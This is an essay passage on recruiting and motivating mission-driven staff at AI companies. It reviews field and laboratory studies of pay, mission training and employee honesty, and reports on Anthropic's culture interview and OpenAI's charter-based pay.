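Higher pay can attract more capable people only if applicants differ a lot in ability. They did in Mexico and Zambia, where capable people also had better alternatives. The Ugandan recruits had similar education and income whichever leaflet they had seen, so BRAC lost prosocial applicants without any obvious gain in talent.

The offers also affected what people thought the job was. Deserranno argues that people infer what a job is like from its pay only when the job is unfamiliar. Both BRAC and the post were new to these villages, and the work was partly selling. A survey in other villages found that being given the highest figure made people 17 per cent more likely to think health promoters worked mainly for money. Zambia's post was also new, but recruits who had seen different posters had similar expectations about the pay and the work.

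These results suggest that an AI company can pay well without driving believers away if applicants already understand its purpose and it selects strictly on ability. But the company can infer belief from its most able recruits' acceptance only if it pays them less than they could earn elsewhere. The experiments measured visits, medical checks and resignations, which don't show whether a recruit would report a flaw that her colleagues wanted to ignore.

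### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic uses a "culture interview", rather than pay, to identify candidates who believe in its mission. Each candidate meets with an employee nominated to conduct it. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop* that one applicant had to say how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Amodei had reportedly questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it. Anthropic does not negotiate pay offers.

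Accounts differ on when the stock question began. Two former employees told Axios it was not previously part of the process, but posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, show that candidates heard it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said the company has had a culture interview "since day one". These accounts could all be true if the interview is old and the question is newer. Interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script, which may be why some candidates remember being asked about a stock crash and others only a general question about giving up revenue for safety.

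A low score in Anthropic's culture interview can eliminate a candidate who has passed every technical round, according to *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026) from the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Interviewers ask repeated follow-up questions about past choices and give credit for well-argued criticism of Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* reports that candidates may not use AI in live interviews unless the company says otherwise. The ban stops candidates from having a model write answers about their values during the interview, but they can still rehearse with one beforehand.

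Google, which owns Google DeepMind, has moved the other way in its technical interviews. Huxiu reports that Google now lets candidates use its Gemini model to see how well they work with AI, which tests skill rather than belief. Journalists have not reported that OpenAI or Google DeepMind asks anything like Anthropic's stock question, but this is weak evidence that neither does, because candidates had been discussing Anthropic's question online for months before Axios reported it.

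### How much the interview can reveal

Interviewers usually test belief in the mission with a hypothetical question, and a candidate who cares only about money can give the same answer as one who believes in the mission. Suppose 40 of every 100 candidates are believers, and 36 of them pass the interview along with 18 of the other 60. Two thirds of those who pass are then believers. If coaching raises the number of non-believers who pass from 18 to 36, the share of believers falls to half.

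Bloomberg reported that applicants to Anthropic were spending an average of $4,600 on coaching. The founder of one preparation company told Bloomberg that a few thousand dollars could raise a candidate's salary by $200,000. With a raise that large, the average spending would pay for itself within a year if it improved the chance of getting the job by 2.3 percentage points. Much of this money presumably goes to technical practice, but candidates can prepare for the culture interview too. Exponent, a coaching company, tells them that a strong candidate admits mistakes, speaks candidly about difficult subjects and habitually considers the risks of her work, all of which an applicant can rehearse.

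Pay at Anthropic is also too high to screen out many people who don't believe in the mission. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, and employees also receive shares. Accepting such an offer is a sign of belief only if another company would have paid the same person more. Even an apparent sacrifice can be hard to interpret. Huxiu reports that Peter Bailis left his job as chief technology officer at the software company Workday to become an ordinary engineer at Anthropic. That might show belief, but a company growing so fast could also attract someone who cared only about the value of its shares.

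The interview may also reward the wrong people. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had "said no, I would not be happy if the stock went to 0", and that they wanted to do the most good while building a lasting business. They thought the interviewer disliked this. Yet as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must strike a similar balance. If interviewers mark such answers down, they favour believers and good liars over people who admit to mixed motives. This would be an especially serious mistake when hiring a tester, whose reports are useful only if she is honest.

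The ban on negotiation might make motivated candidates more candid. In another abstract of the 2005 paper, Delfgaauw and Dur concluded that motivated applicants may hide their enthusiasm in an interview to get a higher offer. At a company that never negotiates, a believer can safely admit she would work for less, as long as her answers in the culture interview don't affect the offer. But a fixed offer doesn't discourage other candidates from pretending to believe.

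*Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei also asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. This is slightly harder to fake because recruits could lose some goodwill with a future employer, although they already have the job by then.

### Conformity and the case for asking anyway

A culture interview could unintentionally fill a company with the uncritical "true believers" whom the Brookings essay describes, because the interviewers are employees who fitted in well enough to be nominated. Huxiu also reports that candidates who raise only surface-level risks from AI products are unlikely to pass. If so, the interview selects for shared values and a belief about how dangerous AI is. Someone who wants AI to benefit humanity but thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger might fail. A like-minded staff is also less likely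 to discover its own mistakes.

Giving candidates credit for criticizing Anthropic is only a partial answer, because some criticisms are easier to make than others. A coach could easily suggest saying that Anthropic is moving too fast, since that criticism appeals to the company's own mission. It would be more telling if candidates who argued that Anthropic overstates the risks also passed.

Anthropic appears willing to lose some talent for the sake of its culture. Moneycontrol's *Anthropic News* (2026) reports that Amodei said the company had turned down very talented people who lacked other qualities it wanted. He explained what he hopes to gain in remarks published by Fortune (2026), saying that with staff the company trusts, "you can really just be entirely unfiltered". Leaders who can speak frankly about problems may get help with them sooner. However, that trust is misplaced if people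 who only pretend to share the company's goals pass the interview.

Even a weak screen can be worth an hour of an employee's time. In the example above, it raises the share of believers from 40 to 50 per cent even after coaching. Candidates also learn from the stock question that the company might one day give up a great deal of money for safety. Some who would hate that may withdraw, and those who join will have less reason to feel misled if it happens.

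The question about a moral quandary is probably more useful, because it asks what a candidate has done rather than what she would do. In Deserranno's study, recruits who had already volunteered in health care were 13 percentage points less likely to quit. A candidate for a testing job might describe reporting a result that her employer did not want to hear. She could invent or embellish the story, but Anthropic could check it with a former colleague.

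## Training employees to believe, and keeping belief as a company grows

If half of a company's recruits don't believe in its mission, as in the coaching example, the company can still try to change what they believe and value after they arrive. Sociologists call this socialisation, and it happens through training, rituals and daily contact.

### How organisations build commitment

The management scholar Charles O'Reilly compared organisations ranging from cults and religious groups to companies with strong cultures, and argued that commitment has the same sources in all of them. Members take part in activities that gradually deepen their commitment. Managers use symbolic acts to help employees see why they are working. Colleagues consistently signal what deserves attention, and the organisation rewards people with recognition and approval. O'Reilly and Jennifer Chatman extended the comparison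 in 1996.

For the tester, the process might begin when she volunteers to explain the company's safety policy to newcomers. Defending it in public gives her some reason to think she believes in it. She notices that her colleagues use the full two weeks for testing, and hears the chief executive thank someone whose discovery delayed a launch. When she finds a flaw herself, she gets the same thanks.

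In this way she picks up a norm. *Leading by Leveraging Culture* (Chatman, 2003) defines norms as shared standards for judging whether behaviour is appropriate, and distinguishes them from rules, such as a required list of tests. It adds that a company must develop its business strategy before it can craft a culture, because the culture has to suit the strategy. A mission-driven company needs a culture in which people will sometimes object to the strategy, which is harder to create.

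Employees' commitment doesn't show that the cause is good, since cults use the same techniques. The commitment may also not be real. Gideon Kunda's *Engineering Culture*, a critical ethnography of a large high-tech corporation, examined the official story that the company's culture drove employees to peak performance and personal fulfilment. Employees of such a company have good reason to repeat that story whether or not they believe it.

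### Identity in place of pay

The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton built socialisation into a model of pay in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations* (2005). An employee's satisfaction is

U = ln y − e + I − t·|e* − e|

Here y is her pay, e is her effort, I is what she gains from belonging to a group, e* is the effort that members of the group think is right, and t is how much it bothers her to depart from it. An "insider" identifies with the company and thinks she should work hard, while an "outsider" thinks she should do only the minimum.

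Suppose that working hard takes an employee 0.2 more effort than doing the minimum, that t is 0.5, and that the company can see how hard she works. An employee with no feelings about it would want 22 per cent more pay to work hard. An insider would want only 11 per cent more, because she would feel bad about slacking. An outsider would want 35 per cent more, because she would feel bad about working hard. Turning an outsider into an insider cuts the extra pay by about two thirds. This saving is especially valuable for work like the tester's, where bonuses work badly.

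Akerlof and Kranton's main example was the military, which pays by rank and length of service and hardly at all by results. On their first day at West Point, the US Army's academy, new cadets give up their clothes, get haircuts and put on uniforms. They then have to keep saluting and reporting to an older cadet until they get every word right. The academy is trying to get them to see their duty to the army as an officer would.

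The two economists also warned that close supervision can backfire, because employees who resent it may identify with one another against management. This would be a hidden drawback of making testers log every experiment.

Their evidence came from ethnographies and accounts of military life, so they could not estimate how much training changes a person's identity. The model also doesn't specify what insiders think is right. Cadets learn to follow orders, and a tester with that kind of loyalty might approve Friday's release because her manager asked her to.

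### The "Discover Your Purpose" trial

In *Meaning at Work*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of "Discover Your Purpose", a programme that a consumer goods multinational designed to help employees work out what they cared about. They randomly chose half of 2,976 white-collar employees in 14 countries for the company to invite, then tracked departures, ratings and pay in both halves over two years.

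Participants spent two weeks on readings and exercises and then attended an eight-hour workshop led by trained colleagues. In small groups, they told stories about what they had loved as children, a challenge that had shaped them, an interest outside work and a success. They looked for what the stories had in common and expressed it in a sentence beginning "My purpose is to". The company's head of human resources had chosen being "a firework artist", because a firework display, like his job, depends on coordinating many separate bursts of creativity. Participants then asked themselves whether they could pursue their purpose in their current job.

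Some evidently decided that they couldn't. About 13 per cent of employees who weren't invited to the programme left each year, and an invitation raised this rate by 2.8 percentage points. The gap appeared within three months and was still there after 16 months, so the programme did not simply speed up departures that would have happened anyway.

Performance improved, partly because of which employees left. The table gives the effect of being invited, in percentage points. Only 65 per cent of those invited attended, and the estimated effect of attending was about twice the effect of being invited.

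| Outcome | Uninvited group before the trial | Total effect | Due to who left | Due to those who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated below standard | 10.4% | −2.6 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Earned a bonus | 75.8% | +3.4 | +2.3 | +1.1 |

Half of the fall in poor ratings therefore came from poor performers leaving, and half from better work by those who stayed. This split is rough, because the 1.3-point estimate for those who left is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Managers also gave the ratings, and most participants who answered a feedback survey had told their manager their purpose, so some managers may have rewarded enthusiasm. The share of top performers did not change.

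The programme did not teach the company's mission, and one exercise began "Forget the Company for a moment". Ashraf and her co-authors use "mission" for a goal that many people can pursue, such as saving endangered species, and "purpose" for something that belongs to one person. Participants reported feeling closer to the company afterwards, but fewer than half of the employees answered that survey, and some of those who felt least close had probably left.

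The trial is also weak evidence that belief can replace bonuses. In the model that Ashraf and colleagues use to explain it, effort is

e = b·a·(1 + λm)

where b is the bonus rate, a is ability, m is how much meaning the job has for the employee and λ is how clearly she sees that meaning. In Besley and Ghatak's model, belief and bonus add up, but here they multiply. Without a bonus nobody makes any effort, however meaningful the job, and the best bonus rate is the same for everyone. The company left its bonus scheme alone and ended up paying out more. Ashraf and colleagues doubted that employees would take part at all if they expected the company to use their new commitment as a reason to cut pay.

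An employee also keeps her sense of purpose when she leaves. It makes other meaningful jobs more attractive to her, so her employer cannot keep all of the gain. The programme still probably paid for itself. It cost about $1,119 per participant, mostly to replace people who left. The company would roughly break even if the improvement lasted one year and earn a 72 per cent return if it lasted two.

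In the company's records from outside the trial, employees who chose to attend the programme were 7 percentage points less likely to leave within a year than those who didn't. The company could easily have mistaken this for an effect of the programme, but better performers were keener to sign up and were likely to stay anyway. Any company that judges its culture by the people who attend its events can make the same mistake.

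### Teaching the organisation's mission

Khan (2023), in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, compared training in an organisation's mission with a bonus. The 710 community health workers in the study visit households in Pakistan's Haripur district to give basic care to women and children. They earn a fixed salary and almost never quit or lose their jobs, so any improvement had to come from existing staff.

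Some of the workers attended three monthly sessions about the mission. They wrote down what they thought it was, watched a video of the district health officer describing it as making sure that no mother or child goes without basic health services, and discussed whether they agreed. Others could earn 25 rupees for each extra household they visited, up to 500 rupees ($3.50) a month, or 2.9 per cent of their salary. Another group got both. Each month, Khan's surveyors asked ten randomly chosen households in each worker's area whether the worker had visited and what she had done.

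| Outcome | No programme | Mission | Bonus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household visited that month | 35.3% | +5.7 | +9.7 | +7.1 |
| Pregnant woman examined, if visited | 35.9% | +6.0 | +0.7* | +5.6 |
| Household screened for tuberculosis, if visited | 36.0% | +5.0 | 0.0* | +4.5 |
| Children vaccinated on time | 88.8% | +3.8 | +2.2* | +5.6 |
| Household visited in the month after the programme | 29.8% | +5.1 | +2.9* | +2.1* |

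*Effects are in percentage points. An asterisk marks those that are not significant at the 10 per cent level.*

The bonus produced more visits, but the mission sessions improved the parts of each visit that earned no bonus. Workers who received both the bonus and the sessions made fewer visits than those who received only the bonus. Khan's explanation is that all three groups worked about 15 minutes longer each day, and those who attended the sessions spent most of the extra time on visits to mothers and children.

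This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of measured and unmeasured tasks, except that the bonus did not make the other tasks worse, and more visits gave workers more chances to do them. In the online appendix to the published version, Khan combined these tasks into a single index. Among visited households, the mission sessions raised the index but the bonus did not. Across all households, visited or not, the bonus raised it by 0.19 standard deviations and the mission sessions by 0.13. The better choice depends on whether an organisation needs more visits or more care during each visit.

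Khan also tested other explanations for the effect. Workers who attended only the health-skills refresher course that accompanied the mission sessions did not improve significantly, and those who heard about the mission did not think they were being watched more closely. The workers who heard about the mission came to see it as closer to their own views. A year later, they were about 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to volunteer for an extra unpaid task, although nobody had to do it because of the pandemic.

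The sessions worked as well one-to-one as in groups of 20 to 30, so peer influence added nothing measurable. But these women work alone in separate communities, and colleagues who share an office probably affect one another more. It is also unclear how long the effect of the training lasts. Workers who had both the training and the bonus showed no significant gain a month after the programmes ended, which is unexpected if the sessions had created a durable belief, though losing the bonus may have discouraged them.

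An AI company should expect less from such training. The Pakistani health department did not normally talk about its mission, so a few sessions could make a difference, but staff at Anthropic already hear about their company's mission constantly. The bonus in Pakistan was also tiny compared with AI company shares, which can make an employee rich.

Neither trial tested whether staff became more honest. *Time, incentives, and the integrity of frontline health data* (Khan and Mustafi, 2026), a later study of health workers' reports, found that the share of false reports rose from about one in ten on Mondays to two thirds by Saturday, as deadlines approached. Paying workers for each visit they reported reduced false reporting, so a bonus does not always make people less truthful.

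### Culture-building at Anthropic and OpenAI

In February 2026, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture. He said he does this because the company has 2,500 people and he can no longer explain the mission to them one at a time. Every two weeks he speaks to the whole company for an hour, in talks that staff call "Dario Vision Quests". He works from a three- or four-page document about the company's models and products, the industry and geopolitics, and then takes questions. He also replies on the company's Slack to concerns that employees raise in surveys.

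Amodei said he wants everyone to trust that their colleagues are there for the right reason. That trust could affect how the tester behaves, because if she thinks the people around her are waiting to sell their shares, she can't infer from their late nights how much safety matters.

Leaders' actions may persuade staff more than their words, especially when those actions cost money. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and that this "set the culture of the company". Staff can also draw conclusions when leaders abandon a commitment. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*, notes that Anthropic dropped a pledge earlier that year to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate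 safety measures. The company blamed competition and a lack of regulation.

Amodei is the main source on how well this works, and he has an interest in saying it works. Many employees attend his talks, but the most enthusiastic listeners may be those who already believed, as with the volunteers for "Discover Your Purpose".

In 2020, the journalist Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* that OpenAI set pay partly by how well employees had absorbed its charter. Employees at one level had to understand and internalise it, more senior staff had to keep their teams' projects consistent with it, and the most senior had to hold others to it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), a summary of Hao's article, described the charter as having taken on a "quasi-religious quality". Hao also found that OpenAI's public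 statements did not match how it worked in private.

Paying people to believe is a form of incentive pay that relies on an unusually poor measure. A manager cannot see whether employees have internalised a document, only whether they talk as if they had, and so may end up rewarding those who quote it well. The requirements for senior staff are better because they concern conduct, and a manager can check whether someone objected to a project that conflicted with the charter.

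Even sincere believers at OpenAI may not have shared a goal. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalled a joke from the company's early days that every employee would describe its goal differently. It is unclear whether OpenAI still judges staff by its charter.

### Why fast hiring can dilute a culture

OpenAI grew from just over 120 employees around the time of Hao's article to about 770 by November 2023, or roughly 60 per cent a year. At that rate, more than a third of the staff have been there less than a year, even if nobody leaves. Ouchi thought newcomers need years to learn a clan's traditions, so a company growing this fast has few people who know them well enough to teach them.

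Besley and Persson (2022), in *Organizational Dynamics*, modelled how a culture passes from senior managers to junior ones. Call the two types of manager believers and careerists, and let μ be the share of believers. An earlier version, *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance* (2017), sets out the steps:

- Each recruit gets a mentor at random.
- If the mentor is a believer, the recruit becomes one too with probability G, which is higher when believers fare better in the organisation than careerists do.
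- If the mentor is a careerist, the recruit becomes a careerist with probability 1 − G.
- A recruit who does not take after her mentor takes after the organisation at large, and so becomes a believer with probability μ.

Together, these give the share of believers among the recruits:

μ + μ(1 − μ)(2G − 1)

If 80 per cent of managers are believers, about 83 per cent of recruits become believers when G is 0.6, but only 77 per cent do when G is 0.4. Belief therefore spreads only while believers do better than careerists. In this model, doing better means getting to run the projects they care about. If an AI company's leaders overrule cautious managers whenever a rival launches a model, recruits will notice, and fewer of them will become cautious.

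When managers care only about their own projects, the organisation ends up with a mixture of types. Leaders delegate most when the majority of managers already want what circumstances call for, which also lets the minority do what they prefer. But if managers also care strongly about others of their own type, there can be a tipping point, as in Ghatak's work with Besley and Xu, above which believers take over and below which they die out.

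The number of managers in the model is fixed, so it does not cover growth directly. Taken literally, it suggests that a company can grow without diluting its culture if every recruit has a mentor, because recruits arrive with no fixed identity and 83 per cent of them become believers, however many there are. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees, 800 of them believers, hires 1,500 people, half of whom already believe. It can mentor only 500 of them, of whom 83 per cent end up as believers, and the other 1,000 stay as they were. The share of believers in the company falls from 80 to 69 per cent. If the tipping point is 70 per cent, the share will keep falling even if the company stops hiring.

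If the company had hired only 250 people and mentored them all, the share would have risen slightly. But slow hiring puts an AI company at a disadvantage when its rivals are growing. A culture that survives growth may also later prove to be the wrong one. Besley and Persson give the example of IBM, whose strong culture suited mainframe computers. IBM's share of the whole computer market fell from 60 per cent in 1970 to 32 per cent by 1980, partly because it missed the rise of smaller machines.

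A persuasive leader can make up for some of this. In Besley and Persson's model, a leader is charismatic if managers would rather please her than follow their own preferences. She can delegate freely, because everyone does what she thinks circumstances require. If managers feel no special loyalty to their own type, the organisation also moves towards the culture that suits it best in the long run, but it drifts back to a mixture if she leaves. If those loyalties are strong, even a charismatic leader who never leaves may fail to rescue an organisation that started with too few managers of the right type.

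## What experiments find about effort and honesty

People who take a job for its mission may also be more conscientious than average, so comparing them with other employees doesn't show how much harder belief in the mission makes people work. Economists have avoided this problem by assigning people to missions at random.

### Letters for the wrong candidate

Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, tested Besley and Ghatak's prediction that belief in a mission and bonuses can replace each other. They needed a mission that some people would oppose, unlike a cancer charity, so they used the 2012 US presidential election. That September they surveyed students at Middlebury College about their politics and asked each student how they would divide $100 between themselves and the campaign of Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. They paid out five of the answers.

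About two weeks later, 207 students came to the laboratory. They first spent 15 minutes addressing and stuffing letters to the college's donors, without pay, so that Carpenter and Gong could measure how fast each one worked. They then had another 15 minutes to do the same with campaign letters to independent voters in a contested Ohio county. Carpenter and Gong randomly assigned each student to a candidate. Everyone received $20, and some also earned a bonus of 50 cents or $1 for each letter. The table gives the average number of campaign letters.

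| Candidate | Fixed $20 | $20 plus bonus | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own side | 14.65 | 16.57 | 13% |
| The opposing side | 6.33 | 11.75 | 86% |

In the groups with and without bonuses combined, matched students produced 72 per cent more letters than mismatched ones. Much of the gap came from students who refused to work at all. A third of the mismatched students produced nothing, compared with one of the 104 matched students. Among those who did some work, matching raised output by only 19 per cent.

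The bonus was poor value when the student already supported the candidate. Because the 50-cent bonus was paid on every letter, each additional letter cost about $4.30 from a matched student and $1.10 from a mismatched one. In Besley and Ghatak's model, by contrast, a given bonus adds the same amount of effort whatever the employee believes. Carpenter and Gong explain the difference by assuming that people get less pleasure from working for a cause as they do more of it. Matched students may also have been close to their top speed.

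Mismatching seems to lower effort more than matching raises it. In the unpaid round, both groups had produced about 14 letters for their own college. On a fixed wage, matched students kept up roughly that pace for their candidate, while mismatched students produced less than half as many. Carpenter and Gong also compared both groups with students who had kept the whole $100 and so presumably cared little about either campaign. Matched students produced 27 per cent more than these students, and mismatched students 43 per cent less. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because students were not randomly assigned to keep the money.

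Matched students who showed stronger devotion by offering their candidate more money did not produce more letters than other matched students either. Being one step away from the candidate on a seven-point political scale made no clear difference to output, but being four steps away reduced it by about seven letters.

For an AI company, this suggests that keeping out people who oppose the mission matters more than finding the most devoted. Hiring an engineer who wants a testing job because he thinks testing delays a useful technology would be a serious mistake, while a tester who is only mildly keen might work as hard as a devoted one. But few employees can dislike their employer's mission as much as a committed Democrat would dislike campaigning for Romney, and Carpenter and Gong treat the 72 per cent as an upper bound.

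### Does it matter whose mission it is?

Differences between respectable missions seem to matter less. *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* (Cassar, 2019) reports three laboratory experiments in which one participant, the principal, set the pay and another, the agent, chose how much effort to make. In the first, an agent's effort produced a donation to a charity the agent had picked, a donation to a charity another participant had picked, or no donation. Agents worked harder when there was a donation, but who had picked the charity made no difference. Cassar then recruited only people with strong charitable motivation and again found no difference. In the third experiment, principals could let agents choose the charity, but agents did not work harder in return.

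Principals who did not care about the donation took advantage of agents who did by offering them less for each unit of work. Principals who cared a great deal offered more, because extra effort meant a larger donation. In Besley and Ghatak's model, too, a principal who values success more pays a larger bonus for it. An employer therefore saves the most from its workers' belief in a mission when it doesn't share that belief. A company whose leaders care about safety as much as its testers do might spend the saving on more testing.

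Other experiments suggest that employers may not realise they can pay workers less when the mission suits them, or may choose not to. An earlier version of the research, *Job mission as a substitute for monetary incentives* (Cassar, 2014), found that agents worked hardest for their preferred charity, but that most principals would not cut pay below what they thought fair. *Incentives for Motivated Agents* (Gerhards, 2013) found that employees of a humanitarian non-profit organisation also worked harder at any given rate of pay when a project matched their preferences. Carpenter and Gong put that increase at 32 per cent, and add that Gerhards's principals failed to realise they could pay matched agents less.

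If the missions of rival AI companies differ no more than those of two respectable charities, believers might work equally hard at any of the companies. That would fit the earlier argument that a believer with similar offers from several companies has no reason to accept less pay.

An employee may also care whether her employer believes in the mission. In *What drives motivated agents*, Koppel and Regner (2019) separated this motive from the wish to see a favourite cause benefit. They paired 108 students as firms and workers. The firm offered a wage of 0 to 50 points and chose whether to give a tenth of its profit to charity, and the worker then chose an effort level from 0 to 10. In some rounds any donation went to the worker's favourite charity, and the worker did not know which one the firm preferred. In others it went to the firm's favourite, which the worker could see.

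Workers put in 13 per cent more effort when the firm gave to charity. They worked hardest when they knew the firm had chosen their favourite charity. When the money went to their favourite but they didn't know which charity the firm preferred, they worked no harder than when the firm had chosen a different one.

This suggests that a tester who believes in safe AI might work harder if she thinks her leaders share that belief, which gives them a reason to spend time persuading her that they do. But the effect was small. At a wage of 10, sharing a charity raised effort by about 0.2, when average effort was around 3, and above a wage of about 25 there was no clear effect. About a quarter of workers did the minimum even when they and the firm agreed. High pay seems to have been enough to motivate workers without a shared mission, which is discouraging for companies that pay as much as AI companies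 do, although the students took home less than €15 on average.

### A donation compared with a raise

In *Corporate Philanthropy and Productivity*, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2014) compared donating to charity with a pay rise of the same cost. They hired 320 students to type bibliographic records into an online database from home, in four one-hour sessions. Each student received £20 for finishing and 2.5 pence for each correct record. In the second and third sessions, some students' work also earned money for a charity of their choice, either a lump sum of £10 or between 5 and 15 pence for each record.

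The donations raised productivity by 13 per cent. Students who had started slowly improved by 30 per cent, while those who had started fast did not respond to donations or to higher pay. For the slow starters, 5 pence to charity worked slightly less well than an extra 5 pence for themselves, but the difference could have been due to chance.

An employer who pays for a mission through donations therefore saves nothing. The employer can save money only if the work itself does good, as safety testing is supposed to. Given the result for fast starters, an AI company that hires only outstanding people may be hiring those whose effort responds least to any reward.

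Students worked no harder when the donation was 15 pence a record than when it was 5 pence a record or a lump sum that did not depend on their work. This is hard to reconcile with Besley and Ghatak's model, in which an agent who cares more about success tries harder to achieve it. Tonin and Vlassopoulos suggest that the donation helped students identify with the job, as in Akerlof and Kranton's account of insiders. If AI researchers are like these students, belief in the mission might make a tester generally diligent without directing her towards the tests that matter most.

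In the final session, students could give part of a 10-pence rate to charity, which received double what they gave up, and about half did. *When Too Good Is Too Much* (Rilke, 2020) reports a field experiment with 944 online workers. Productivity rose when a small or moderate part of the wage went to a good cause, but when the part was large, productivity fell and fewer people took the job.

A good cause can also put workers off if they suspect the employer's motives. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes an experiment by Cassar and Stephan Meier in which 3,000 temporary workers wrote advertising slogans. When the employer offered no donation, 61 per cent wrote a second set. When it offered to give money to Doctors Without Borders, 52 per cent did, and even fewer did when the gift depended on the extra slogans. Meier concluded that workers have to believe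 an employer's good works are authentic. An AI company that presents its mission as a reason to work weekends could get a similar response.

### Good works and cheating

Hard work and honesty also don't always go together. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 1,500 people and told some of them about the employer's good works. In that group, 24 per cent more people cheated the employer by shirking their main task. In the 2017 version of the paper, which covered more than 3,000 workers, the increase was 20 per cent. Both figures are relative increases in the number of people who cheated, not percentage points.

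The workers transcribed images of text through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. According to Quartz, they received a tenth of their pay in advance and earned money even for images they reported as illegible. They could therefore cheat by keeping the advance and doing nothing, or by falsely claiming that they couldn't read an image. Some learned that the employer would donate to the children's charity UNICEF. Chicago Booth reports that this news made more people cheat but had no significant effect on the quality of the work.

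List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which people allow themselves to do something wrong because they have done, or belong to, something good. People like to think of themselves as decent, and a good deed lets them misbehave a little without changing that opinion. A tester who feels all week that she is protecting humanity might not feel bad about skipping the last two days of her search.

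Two details of the experiment support this explanation. Cheating rose by 30 per cent when the employer said the donation was made on the workers' behalf, which let them take some of the credit, and by less when it did not say this. Cheating also rose with the size of the donation, by 25 per cent when it equalled about 5 per cent of wages and by more than half when it equalled nearly 30 per cent. But according to Chicago Booth, the donation came out of the wages on offer, so some workers may have cheated simply because they resented the lower pay.

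Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, doubted that the result would apply to ordinary companies. They pointed out that the main results in the 2017 draft were statistically significant only when the message included the words "on behalf of all workers", which few real employers would use. This objection is weaker for an AI company with a mission, because its leaders tell employees that they are personally helping to make AI safe. Those employees have more reason to feel they have earned moral credit than someone whose employer donates to UNICEF.

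### When an employer's values reduce cheating

Burbano and Chiles found the opposite in their own experiments. For the 2018 paper, they hired workers on the same marketplace to call phone numbers that the researchers secretly owned, so they knew which calls the workers had made. Workers who read about the employer's good works misreported, on average, 0.65 fewer of their five calls, about the same reduction as signing an honour code produced. The message did not reduce false claims for bonuses. Workers who said they volunteered for charities were more likely to misbehave, as moral licensing would predict for individuals.

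A larger experiment tested statements of values alongside monitoring. Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, paid 3,907 workers $1.50 each to copy text into contact forms on five interior designers' websites. Workers could then earn a bonus of 10 cents for leaving a designer a voicemail or 25 cents for getting answers to a survey. The researchers ran all five websites and never answered the phone, so every claim of a completed survey was a lie. Before starting, some workers read that the employer valued honesty and fairness, and others that it gave 5 per cent of its profits to the community and the environment. Some also read that the employer would check 5 per cent of jobs.

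| What workers read | Skipped at least one website | Claimed at least one false bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 20.4% | 7.6%* |
| Good works | 18.8% | 8.7% |
| Warning of checks | 19.8% | 6.9%* |
| Ethics and warning | 17.7%* | 7.3%* |
| Good works and warning | 18.5% | 6.0%* |

*An asterisk marks a figure that differs from the "no message" figure at the 10 per cent significance level.*

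The effect of good works alone becomes significant only after adjusting for differences between workers, such as age and income. The warning reduced false claims at least as much as either statement of values, and adding a statement of values to the warning made little further difference. Burbano and Chiles suspect that monitoring makes workers feel distrusted and so less inclined to share the employer's values. Of those who read the warning, 72 per cent said the employer trusted its workers, compared with 78 per cent of the others.

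In this experiment, cheating was no more common among workers who got both a statement of values and a warning than among those who got only the statement. The result gives no sign that supervision turned workers against their employer, as Akerlof and Kranton feared it could. A strong culture is therefore no reason for a company in this position to stop checking on its employees.

Most of the cheating came from a minority. Only 2 per cent of workers who filled in every form claimed a false bonus, compared with more than half of those who skipped all five. A worker's approval rating from earlier jobs predicted misconduct better than any other personal characteristic that Burbano and Chiles recorded. An employer choosing a tester would probably learn more about her honesty from her previous managers than from her opinion of the mission.

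### Why the findings conflict

Both teams used small tasks on the same marketplace, so the type of worker is unlikely to explain why their results differ. The way the employer described its good works is a more likely explanation. Burbano and Chiles argue that a message reduces misconduct when workers come to feel they share the employer's values, whereas List and Momeni used wording that encouraged workers to take credit for someone else's gift.

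Research on helpfulness at work suggests that pressure also matters. Chicago Booth describes surveys and experiments in which Sam Yam and three co-authors asked employees why they did favours for colleagues. Only those who felt obliged to help later felt entitled, which led to misconduct such as taking things from the office. If pressure has this effect, moral licensing is a bigger risk where a company rewards displays of belief, as OpenAI reportedly did when it tied pay to its charter, than where employees believe sincerely.

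There is also some doubt about how common moral licensing is. Strang (2023) had people make a first donation, which others could sometimes observe, and then a second, anonymous one. Moral licensing predicts that people who gave more because they were watched would give less later. Strang found that being watched had no effect on the second donation. But it had barely changed the first one either, so the experiment was not a strong test.

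### Doing wrong for the employer

In all these experiments, the person who cheated gained at the employer's expense. Burbano and Chiles excluded misconduct that might benefit the organisation. Such misconduct may be the greater danger for a mission-driven company, because someone who would never steal from the company might still lie to protect it.

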